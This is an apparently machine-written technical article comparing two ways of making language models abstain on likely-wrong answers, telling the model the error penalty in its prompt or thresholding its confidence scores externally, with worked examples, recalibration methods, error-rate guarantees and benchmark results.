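# Telling a language model the penalty for errors versus thresholding its confidence from outside

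## Error penalties, answering thresholds and the two ways of applying them

Instructed self-abstention and external thresholding are two ways to keep a language model from giving answers that are probably wrong. Under both, the system may decline a question, and a wrong answer carries a larger penalty than no answer. In instructed self-abstention, the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model decides whether to answer. In external thresholding, the model answers every question, and a separate program releases only the answers whose confidence scores exceed a cutoff.

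Without such a device, models often guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the acronym PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing partly to scoring. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

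Suppose an operator wants an answer to the PGGB question only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. To use instructed self-abstention, the operator adds a scoring rule to the prompt that gives one point for a correct answer, minus three for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. The model then replies with an expansion of the acronym or with the word "ABSTAIN". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt, which describes the model as a "careful expert test-taker" and lists the points for each outcome. To use an external threshold, the operator leaves out the points and asks for a best answer. The model returns its forced answer, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and the program obtains a confidence score for it, say 0.4. Because 0.4 is below 0.75, the program shows the user "I don't know".

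Builders of classifiers used both arrangements long before language models existed. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call a program that inspects a model's output and then accepts or refuses it a dependent rejector. Engineers can add one to a finished model, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it uses. In an integrated rejector, refusal is one of the model's own outputs. Prediction and refusal can then adapt to each other during training, but nobody can separate their effects afterwards. A language model given the penalty in its prompt is only loosely an integrated rejector, because an integrated rejector typically learns from a training objective that already counts refusals, whereas the prompted model receives the penalty after training.

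### The answering rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and let λ be the penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering pays when p(1 + λ) − λ is greater than 0, which means when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. For a penalty of 3, t is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it is better not to answer. At exactly 75%, answering and not answering have the same expected score.

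Kalai and colleagues test models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making, as on an ordinary accuracy benchmark. When the penalty is already high, increasing it further moves the threshold very little. Going from 9 to 100, the highest penalty Wang and colleagues use, raises the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.99. The penalty needed to produce a desired threshold t is λ = t/(1 − t).

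A second common scale has no negative points. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns partial credit equal to t. Answering earns p on average, so it has the higher expected score when p > t, as before. The two scales differ only in their zero and unit, since subtracting t from every score on the second and dividing by 1 − t gives the first. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, which subtracts t but does not divide. At a threshold of 0.75, the three scales give these scores:

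| Scale | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Advantage of answering over abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | 4p − 3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | p − 0.75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | p − 0.75 |

At a given threshold, all three scales rank any set of systems the same way, but their numbers are not interchangeable. An average of 0.2 points per question on the first scale is 0.8 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The equivalence also concerns expected scores, and a model that reads the rule in a prompt might respond differently to an error penalty than to credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues, who propose stating the rule in the prompt, mostly tell models about credit for abstaining because they find it easier to understand. A small check with error penalties suggested similar performance.

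The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs and relates the resulting error rate to the rejection rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) states Chow's rule in its usual form, which is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. Work on classifiers usually counts losses instead of points. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. With the penalty of 3, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a mistake scores 4 less, so the loss from a rejection is a quarter of the loss from an error. That makes c 0.25 and the threshold again 0.75.

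Applying Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the probability that a prediction is correct exceeds a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8. Even knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on is hard, though. Fumera and colleagues stress that Chow's guarantee of an optimal trade-off assumes the probabilities are known exactly. They show that when the probabilities are estimated, in some cases no single threshold produces the best set of rejections.

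### Coverage, risk and the quality of a confidence score

Accuracy alone is not enough to describe a system that may abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two measures, coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong, its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 12.5%. Raising the confidence cutoff for answering usually lowers both. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the cutoff changes.

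Utility, the average score per question, combines the two once somebody has named a penalty. On the error-penalty scale

utility = (1 + λ) × coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

For the system just described, at a penalty of 3, that gives 4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.125 − 0.75) = 0.2. As Terven and colleagues point out for their own version of the formula, utility is positive only if the accuracy of the released answers exceeds the threshold. Always abstaining is a serious baseline because it scores 0, which beats any system with negative utility. Its selective risk is undefined, since there are no answers to count.

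Confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration and ranking. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues explain this with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Scores rank answers well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

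Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking answers usefully, and they can rank answers well without being calibrated. If a model is right on 62% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.62, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer, because any cutoff releases every answer or none. Halving a set of accurate probabilities preserves their ranking, but a cutoff of 0.75 then releases nothing, since no score can exceed 0.5. Recalibration on labelled examples can correct the halved scores by mapping 0.4 back to 0.8, because 80% of the answers with that score are correct, but it can't separate answers that all have the same score.

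Experiments with language models draw their scores mainly from three signals:

- Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer.
- P(True) is the probability the model puts on the word "True" when a further prompt presents a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct.
- Verbalized confidence is a probability or a level of certainty that the model writes out, such as "80%" or "fairly sure".

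The confidence signals can differ for the same answer, and any of them can be poorly calibrated. An external threshold can use whichever signal works best. Instructed self-abstention involves no choice of signal, because the model decides whether to answer or abstain in its reply.

### A cutoff for each question and an average error rate

Operators often express their aim as an error rate, for instance that at most a quarter of the answers may be wrong. This target differs from a threshold of 0.75, and the difference can be large.

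The table lists ten questions from safest to riskiest, on which a model's chances of being right are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Its last two columns give the expected result of answering every question down to that row, with a penalty of 3 per error.

| Chance of being right | Expected score on this question | Selective risk so far | Total score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
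| 0.95 | 0.8 | 5.0% | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 7.5% | 1.4 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 10.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 12.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | −0.2 | 16.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | −0.6 | 20.0% | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 24.3% | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | −1.4 | 28.8% | −1.2 |
| 0.30 | −1.8 | 33.3% | −3.0 |
| 0.20 | −2.2 | 38.0% | −5.2 |

A cutoff of 0.75 releases the first four answers. Their expected error rate is 12.5%, half the 25% a reader might expect from the cutoff, and their total score of 2.0 is the highest possible. A limit of 25% on the average error rate allows three more answers, which raises the expected error rate to 24.3% and lowers the total score to 0.2. Each of the three loses points on average, and the last is no more likely to be right than wrong. They fit under the limit only because the first four answers bring the average down.

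*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares a fixed penalty for each rejection with two other aims, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also sets out. One is to answer as many questions as possible within a limit on selective risk, and the other is to minimise selective risk at a required coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, in which the system accepts answers whose individual risk is below a cutoff and refuses those above it. Only the position of the cutoff varies. With a fixed rejection penalty, the cutoff equals that penalty. With a limit on average risk, it equals the limit plus a non-negative amount that depends on the whole mix of questions, so it is usually looser than the cutoff set by a rejection penalty of the same value.

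In the ten-question example, the cutoff on individual risk is 0.25 under the fixed cost. Under the 25% average limit it is 0.6, the risk of the question with a 0.4 chance of being right. Always answering that question would push the expected error rate above 25%, so the optimal policy of Franc and colleagues answers it at random, one time in seven, which brings the rate to exactly 25%. The expected total score is then zero. By the utility formula, any system whose selective risk equals 1 − t has a utility of 0, so at a penalty of 3, an operator who sets the average limit at 25% and uses all of it gets the same score as one who switches the system off.

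The two aims also require different things of the confidence score. For an average limit, a good ranking is enough, because labelled examples can show where along the ranking the limit falls. Geifman and El-Yaniv built a method that relies only on the order of the scores. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the system still answered almost 60% of the time, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's top five. A cutoff taken straight from the formula for t is not fitted to labelled examples, so if the program compares a score with 0.75, a score of 0.75 has to mean a 75% chance of being right.

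In instructed self-abstention, the distinction depends on how the instruction is worded. "Answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right" and "make sure that at least 75% of your answers are right" are different instructions, and a model that followed the second perfectly would break the first. A fair comparison of the two methods has to apply the same rule to both.

### Why the two methods should agree

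Suppose that a model has a usable credence for each answer, meaning its own probability that the answer is correct, and that it acts on this credence. Given a penalty of 3, it answers when its credence is above 0.75 and abstains otherwise. An outside program that reads the same credence and applies the same cutoff will release the same answers, so coverage, selective risk and utility will match. On the ten questions above, if the credences are accurate, both methods will answer the first four and their expected score will be 2.0.

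The two methods could easily give different results. The model might read the penalty and answer all ten questions anyway, for an expected loss of 5.2 points, while a program working from confidence scores for the same answers gains 2.0. The information needed for a good decision could then be obtained from the model, but its own decisions would not reflect it. Wang and colleagues describe the issue as whether a model's confidence estimates are faithful to its actions. But a poor decision by the model is only one possible cause of the difference. The outside score may not measure the model's credence at all, particularly after recalibration on labelled examples that the model never saw, and the prompt that states the penalty may change the answers as well as the choice to give them. If a model has a usable credence and acts on it, the two methods should give similar results, so a gap needs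 explaining.

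## How an external threshold works and where it fails

A program that applies an external threshold requires the model to answer each question and obtains a confidence score for the answer. It converts the score into an estimated probability that the answer is right, then compares that estimate with the threshold t to decide whether to release or withhold the answer. The conversion relies on labelled questions, whose correct answers the operator already knows.

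Terven and colleagues publish the prompts for such a program. One tells the model "Give your best short answer, even if uncertain. Do not abstain." Another shows the question together with the proposed answer and asks for the single word True or False. The program then reads the model's logits for those two words, a logit being the raw number from which a model computes a token's probability. If z is the logit for True minus the logit for False, then

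P(True) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A z of 2.2 gives a P(True) of 0.9. Suppose that only 52% of answers with this score are right on the labelled questions. At a threshold of 0.65, the program withholds the answer because it compares the threshold with 0.52, not with the raw score of 0.9.

A model sometimes fails to answer a question even when instructed to. Terven and colleagues tested their program on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The model abstained or gave an invalid reply on 216 of the TriviaQA questions and 151 of the NQ-Open ones. The program rejects such replies, so its coverage could not exceed 89% on TriviaQA or 70% on NQ-Open. The program also cannot improve an answer, so if a model's forced answers are right on 40 questions out of 100, no cutoff will yield more than 40 correct answers.

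### Where the score comes from

Besides the three signals described earlier, programs can use the agreement between repeated answers or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The signals differ in the model access and computation they require and in their typical errors.

| Signal | Access | Extra work per answer | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None | Reflects the wording as well as the facts |
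| P(True) | Probabilities of the next token | One short query | Often far too high |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None, or one short query | Clusters on a few high values |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | Several more answers, compared by meaning | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |
| Probe | Internal activations | Running a small classifier | Goes out of date when the model changes |

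Token-probability confidence requires the least extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. But they apply to a particular string of words. If a model assigns high probability to one city but might write either "New York" or "New York City", each version gets only part of that probability.

P(True) concerns correctness directly, but its value can depend on the format of the query. A model may favour one position regardless of which option is there, so Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, labels the two options A and B, asks the question with the options in both orders and averages the results.

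Verbalized confidence is available even from a chatbot that returns only text, but its values are often too coarse for a cutoff. In the four released models that Moon studied most closely, 64% to 99% of the stated confidences were 0.9 or higher, while none of the twelve model versions in the main experiment got more than 61% of its forced answers right. Versions of one of these models, SmolLM3, stated a confidence of exactly 0.75 on 32% to 75% of the questions. With a cutoff of 0.75, the outcome for all those questions depends on how the program treats ties.

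The usual measure of agreement is semantic entropy. The program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Low entropy means that the model keeps giving answers with the same meaning. Terven and colleagues note that this check can miss errors the model makes consistently. Entropy is also not a probability, so it can't be meaningfully compared directly with t.

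How well a filter ranks answers depends heavily on its confidence signal. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, with each filter set to release the same number of answers. When the filter used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, so the filter withheld far fewer correct answers. A probe performed about as well, with 31.5% of its released answers wrong, compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. The probe needs no additional samples for each answer, but someone has to grade a set of answers to train it.

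Further training can make a model's confidence signal less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues trained the three models to answer more accurately, the models' own signals often became worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe refitted to each updated model kept its ranking ability much better. An operator who updates a model therefore has to check the filter again, even if the update improved the answers.

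### Recalibration

Three methods of recalibration are common. Temperature scaling divides z by a number T, which the operator chooses to fit the labelled answers. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, replaces z with αz + β, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch or compress them. The table applies both methods to three raw scores, using made-up parameter values.

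| Raw P(True) | z | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Logistic, α = 0.5 and β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.985 | 4.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.5. If answers with that score are right only 27% of the time, the logistic method can correct the error but temperature scaling can't.

Isotonic recalibration fits a rising step function to the observed results instead of using a fixed formula. Suppose four equally large groups of answers have raw scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and are right 30%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the time. The two middle groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 45%. This flexibility helps when the distortion has an irregular shape, but each step may be based on only a few labelled answers.

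If T and α are positive, none of these methods can rank an answer above one with a higher P(True). In the table, releasing every answer whose logistic score exceeds 0.75 is the same as releasing every answer whose raw score exceeds 0.985. Recalibration therefore changes only where the cutoff falls on a fixed ranking. If right and wrong answers are mixed at the top of that ranking, they stay mixed. Isotonic recalibration can also lose a little information, because answers on the same step get the same score.

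Terven and colleagues observed both effects on TriviaQA. Logistic recalibration reduced the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

### Three filters on the same answers

Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning switched off. They compared three filters on the same forced answers, including one that used raw P(True) and one that used P(True) after logistic recalibration on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions.

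For the third, they trained a selector, which is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. The original model answered 2,000 other TriviaQA questions four times each, and they trained the selector to predict which of the 8,000 answers matched the reference. The selector sees only a question and a proposed answer. They trained it three times with different random seeds and recalibrated each version on the same 500 questions.

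The test thresholds (t) were 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. The results below are averages over the two thresholds, except for selective risk, which is calculated from all released answers pooled together. Utility is on Terven and colleagues' scale, where a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

| Filter | TriviaQA utility | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open utility | Coverage | Selective risk |
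|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined |

On TriviaQA, thresholding the raw score did worse than always abstaining because the program released too many answers. Recalibration fixed that, but nearly all of its gain came at the lower threshold, 0.65. There the recalibrated filter answered 40% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong, below the 35% at which utility falls to zero. At 0.85 it released only two answers out of 2,000. Both were correct, but an operator who required that level of reliability would have received almost no answers.

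At the same threshold of 0.85, the selector answered 21% of the questions and got 11% of them wrong. Its advantage came from better ranking (AUROC 0.852). More labels alone did not help, since utility stayed at 0.024 when Terven and colleagues used the 8,000 training labels to fit another logistic curve to the original P(True). The selector's lead over the recalibrated filter was 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). Training all three versions took less than two hours on one machine, so obtaining graded answers is a greater burden than computing. Because the selector has learned from the reference answers, its score no longer reflects only the original model's confidence in its answer.

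Confidence scores calibrated on one set of questions can be miscalibrated on another. Terven and colleagues applied their TriviaQA recalibration unchanged to NQ-Open, as an operator without labels for the new questions would have to. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the answers the recalibrated filter released should have been right, but 63% were wrong. The selector ranked the NQ-Open answers quite well, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648 for P(True), but 46% of the answers it released at that threshold were wrong, so it too scored below zero. Moon saw a similar failure when carrying recalibration from TriviaQA to PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

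Part of the poor result on NQ-Open comes from the grading. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if, after minor normalization, it exactly matched a listed reference answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right in meaning. Correcting just the reviewed cases raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and left its advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. Strict grading also affects the filter itself. If the grader rejects valid answers among the labelled questions, recalibration produces probabilities that are too low, and the program withholds answers it should release.

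### How many labels are enough

Moon measured how much additional labels help on OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The test used 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75. Moon used isotonic recalibration, with labels only from other TriviaQA questions. Scores are on the penalty scale, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Dividing them by 4 makes them comparable with those of Terven and colleagues.

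| Labelled answers | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| None (raw P(True)) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

A hundred labels removed most of the loss, 200 were enough to beat always abstaining, and the remaining 2,340 added little. Raw P(True) with a threshold of 0.75 also scored below always abstaining on average across Moon's twelve model versions, so the loss was not limited to one model.

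The number of labels matters most near the cutoff. With all 2,540 labels, the filter released 10% of the test answers at a threshold of 0.75. The same share of 100 labelled answers would be ten. If such answers are really right 70% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that at least eight of the ten will be right, which would make the group look safe enough to release. Higher thresholds make the problem worse, because fewer answers score that highly and the penalty for each mistake is larger. Even with all the labels, Moon's filter scored −0.016 at a threshold of 0.9, where it answered 1.4% of the questions, compared with +0.112 at 0.5.

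### Rating confidence across all thresholds

A confidence score that works at 0.65 may be useless at 0.85, as the recalibrated filter on TriviaQA was. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure that covers every threshold at once, the Behavioral Alignment Score. Take an answer with confidence s. At every threshold up to s, the program releases it, earning 1 point if it is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. At higher thresholds the program withholds it and scores 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight for each, gives the answer a score of

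- s if it is right,
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

The Behavioral Alignment Score is the mean of the scores for all questions. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.8, and a wrong one loses about 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 loses 3.6, because the program would have released it even under very high penalties. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0, like a system that always abstains.

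If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Overstating confidence lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.23 if the model reports 0.6, 0.16 if it reports 0.3, and −0.02 if it reports 0.9.

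Wu and colleagues applied the measure to the verbalized confidence of twelve models from 2024 and 2025. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all the models scored above zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models get wrong, all scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. More familiar measures, such as calibration error and the area under the risk-coverage curve, can miss such differences. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were almost equal on both for SimpleQA, but Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and Mistral Medium −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with a confidence close to 1.

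How the model was asked for its confidence had a large effect. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and took the most likely one, Llama 3.3's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Isotonic recalibration on 1,000 labelled questions brought it to +0.024. With GPT-oss-120B, 50 labels were enough to raise the score from −0.66 to about zero.

These improvements are smaller than they look. Llama 3.3 answered 19.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.194, it would have scored about 0.020 by the formula above, almost the same as after recalibration. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the resulting confidence values were hardly better than a constant at picking out the correct answers.

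The average can also mislead an operator who plans to use a single threshold, because it gives the range from 0.1 to 0.2 as much weight as the range from 0.8 to 0.9. Wu and colleagues offer a version with adjustable weights, under which honest reporting is still the best strategy.

### Guarantees about the error rate

Recalibration produces confidence estimates but does not guarantee a limit on the finished system's errors. Conformal and risk-control methods use labelled questions to choose a cutoff that keeps errors within a stated limit, provided those questions resemble the ones users will ask. What the limit means depends on which questions are included when measuring errors.

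Suppose an operator has 999 labelled questions and wants at most a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer to a new question. The program lowers the confidence cutoff as far as it can while releasing no more than 49 wrong answers on the labelled questions. It allows for one more error on the new question, which makes at most 50 errors in 1,000 questions. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 questions was equally likely, it is no more likely than any other to be among the 50. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most 5%, however bad the confidence score is.

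This limit applies to all questions, including those the program declines. The share of all questions that receive a wrong answer equals coverage times selective risk. If the program answers 100 questions out of 1,000, it can get 50 of them wrong and stay within the 5% limit, even though half of its answers are wrong. Terven and colleagues make this distinction about conformal abstention, and their results include an extreme case. At a threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated filter released an answer to only one of the 500 NQ-Open questions, and that answer was wrong, so the selective risk was 100% even though only 0.2% of the questions received a wrong answer.

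Limiting the error rate among released answers is harder. Raising the cutoff can never increase the number of wrong answers released, but it can increase their share by removing correct ones. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, handle this with confidence bounds. For each possible cutoff, they count the labelled answers that the program would release, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. They then add a margin for bad luck. The simpler of their two bounds, named after Hoeffding, is

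k/n + √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)),

where γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate lies above the bound. With 10 errors in 200 released answers and a γ of 5%, the observed rate is 5% and the bound is 13.7%. Their other option, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for counts of successes and failures, gives about 8.3%. The program chooses the cutoff that releases the most answers while its bound stays within the operator's limit. If no cutoff qualifies, it reports that it cannot meet the limit.

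The more cutoffs a program tries, the more likely it is that one will look good by chance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem therefore requires K cutoffs fixed in advance and allows each a failure probability of δ/K, where δ is the accepted probability of failure overall. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program then either finds no acceptable cutoff or finds one whose true error rate is within the limit. The proof assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than exchangeability.

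Strict error limits require many labels. Even if every released answer in the labelled set is right, the exact bound needs 59 such answers to support a 5% limit with 95% confidence at a single cutoff. Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with semantic entropy as the score, splitting the data at random 100 times. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a 10% limit, the exact bound let the program answer 83% of the questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With a 5% limit, the program answered 39% of the questions. For six of the seven models, the Hoeffding bound could not support the 5% limit in any of the 100 splits.

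The experiments do not follow the theorem exactly. Dong and Shinnou try every score in the labelled set as a cutoff and use the full δ each time. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which goes through the cutoffs in order and stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues to the end and keeps the last cutoff that passes. The error rates still stayed within the limit in most settings, but not for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. At the 5% limit, the program found a cutoff in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%.

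The theorem would not rule out such a result, because it counts every run that finds no acceptable cutoff as a success. If 90% of runs find none and δ is 10%, every cutoff the program finds could break the limit. A certified cutoff therefore deserves less trust when the same procedure usually finds no acceptable cutoff.

In these guarantees, an error is any answer the grader marks as wrong. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accept an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference is high enough, and by this standard Qwen2.5-7B gets 12.5% of all questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the grader and found 22% errors among the answers that a filter for the same model released at 73% coverage. That is 16% of all questions, not counting errors among the withheld answers. The prompts and the selection of questions also differed, but a lenient grader would produce the same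 pattern, and the rate of false answers could exceed a 10% limit that was met under such a grader.

Even when the risk-control guarantee holds fully, it limits only the average error rate of the released answers. It does not provide a trustworthy probability for each answer, which the program needs to apply a threshold such as 0.75.

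## What happens when the model is told the penalty and decides for itself

In instructed self-abstention, the model has to do four things within a single reply:

1. treat abstention as a reply it is free to give,
2. estimate the probability that its best answer is correct,
3. compare the estimate with the threshold t,
4. answer or abstain according to the result.

Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model gives an answer that has only a 40% chance of being right. We can't tell from the reply whether the model answered without evaluating the option to abstain, estimated its chance of being right at 90%, or estimated it correctly but answered anyway. An operator who uses an external threshold can inspect the answer, the score and the cutoff separately, but when the model decides for itself, experimenters have to change the prompt to isolate the steps.

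Moon calls a model "threshold-compliant" if it answers whenever it estimates that its chance of being right is above t, and abstains otherwise. Compliance helps the model's score only if these estimates are accurate enough. A model that is certain of all its answers complies by answering every question, and it loses points on every mistake.

### How prompts state the rule

Prompts differ in how much they leave the model to work out. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold. They tell the model "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Moon reuses this wording and also tests an older one from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which begins "Answer only if you are >75% confident, since mistakes are penalized 3 points". The original gave a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which Moon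 corrected to the 3 that the formula requires.

Other prompts list only points. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tell the model what it gets for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and ask it to score as high as possible. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score.) Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, typically offer 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that reads such a prompt has to work out the threshold before it can apply it. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns c, answering pays when

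p > (b + c)/(a + b).

The points in I-CALM therefore imply a threshold of 0.7, a number that the prompt never mentions.

### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open-rubric question if the model can see how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They propose adding such rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students adapt to the marking rules of an exam.

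In February 2026, researchers tested this on four models using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The table gives the average score per question on the error-penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. The figures for penalties of 3 and 9 are from the study, as quoted by Moon.

| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
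| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose. At the two higher penalties, however, they abstained far too little, and all four would have scored better by refusing every question. The best score at a penalty of 9 was −1.01, from Claude Opus 4.5. Since each mistake subtracted 9 points and each correct answer added 1, it must have answered at least 11% of all the questions wrongly.

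Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, which would be a failure of the second step, estimating the chance of being right. But a model with accurate estimates would get the same scores if it compared them with a threshold that was too low, so the scores alone do not show which step failed.

The study shows that models can stop abstaining when told to. When the prompt gave no rule about abstaining, the smaller GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so about nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had therefore been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, even though the prompt hadn't stated a penalty for errors.

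Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard. The model answers twice and then judges, in a separate prompt, whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the program returns "I don't know". When the models were told the rule, this safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. Because the second answer provides new information, the gain doesn't prove that the models had ignored something they knew.

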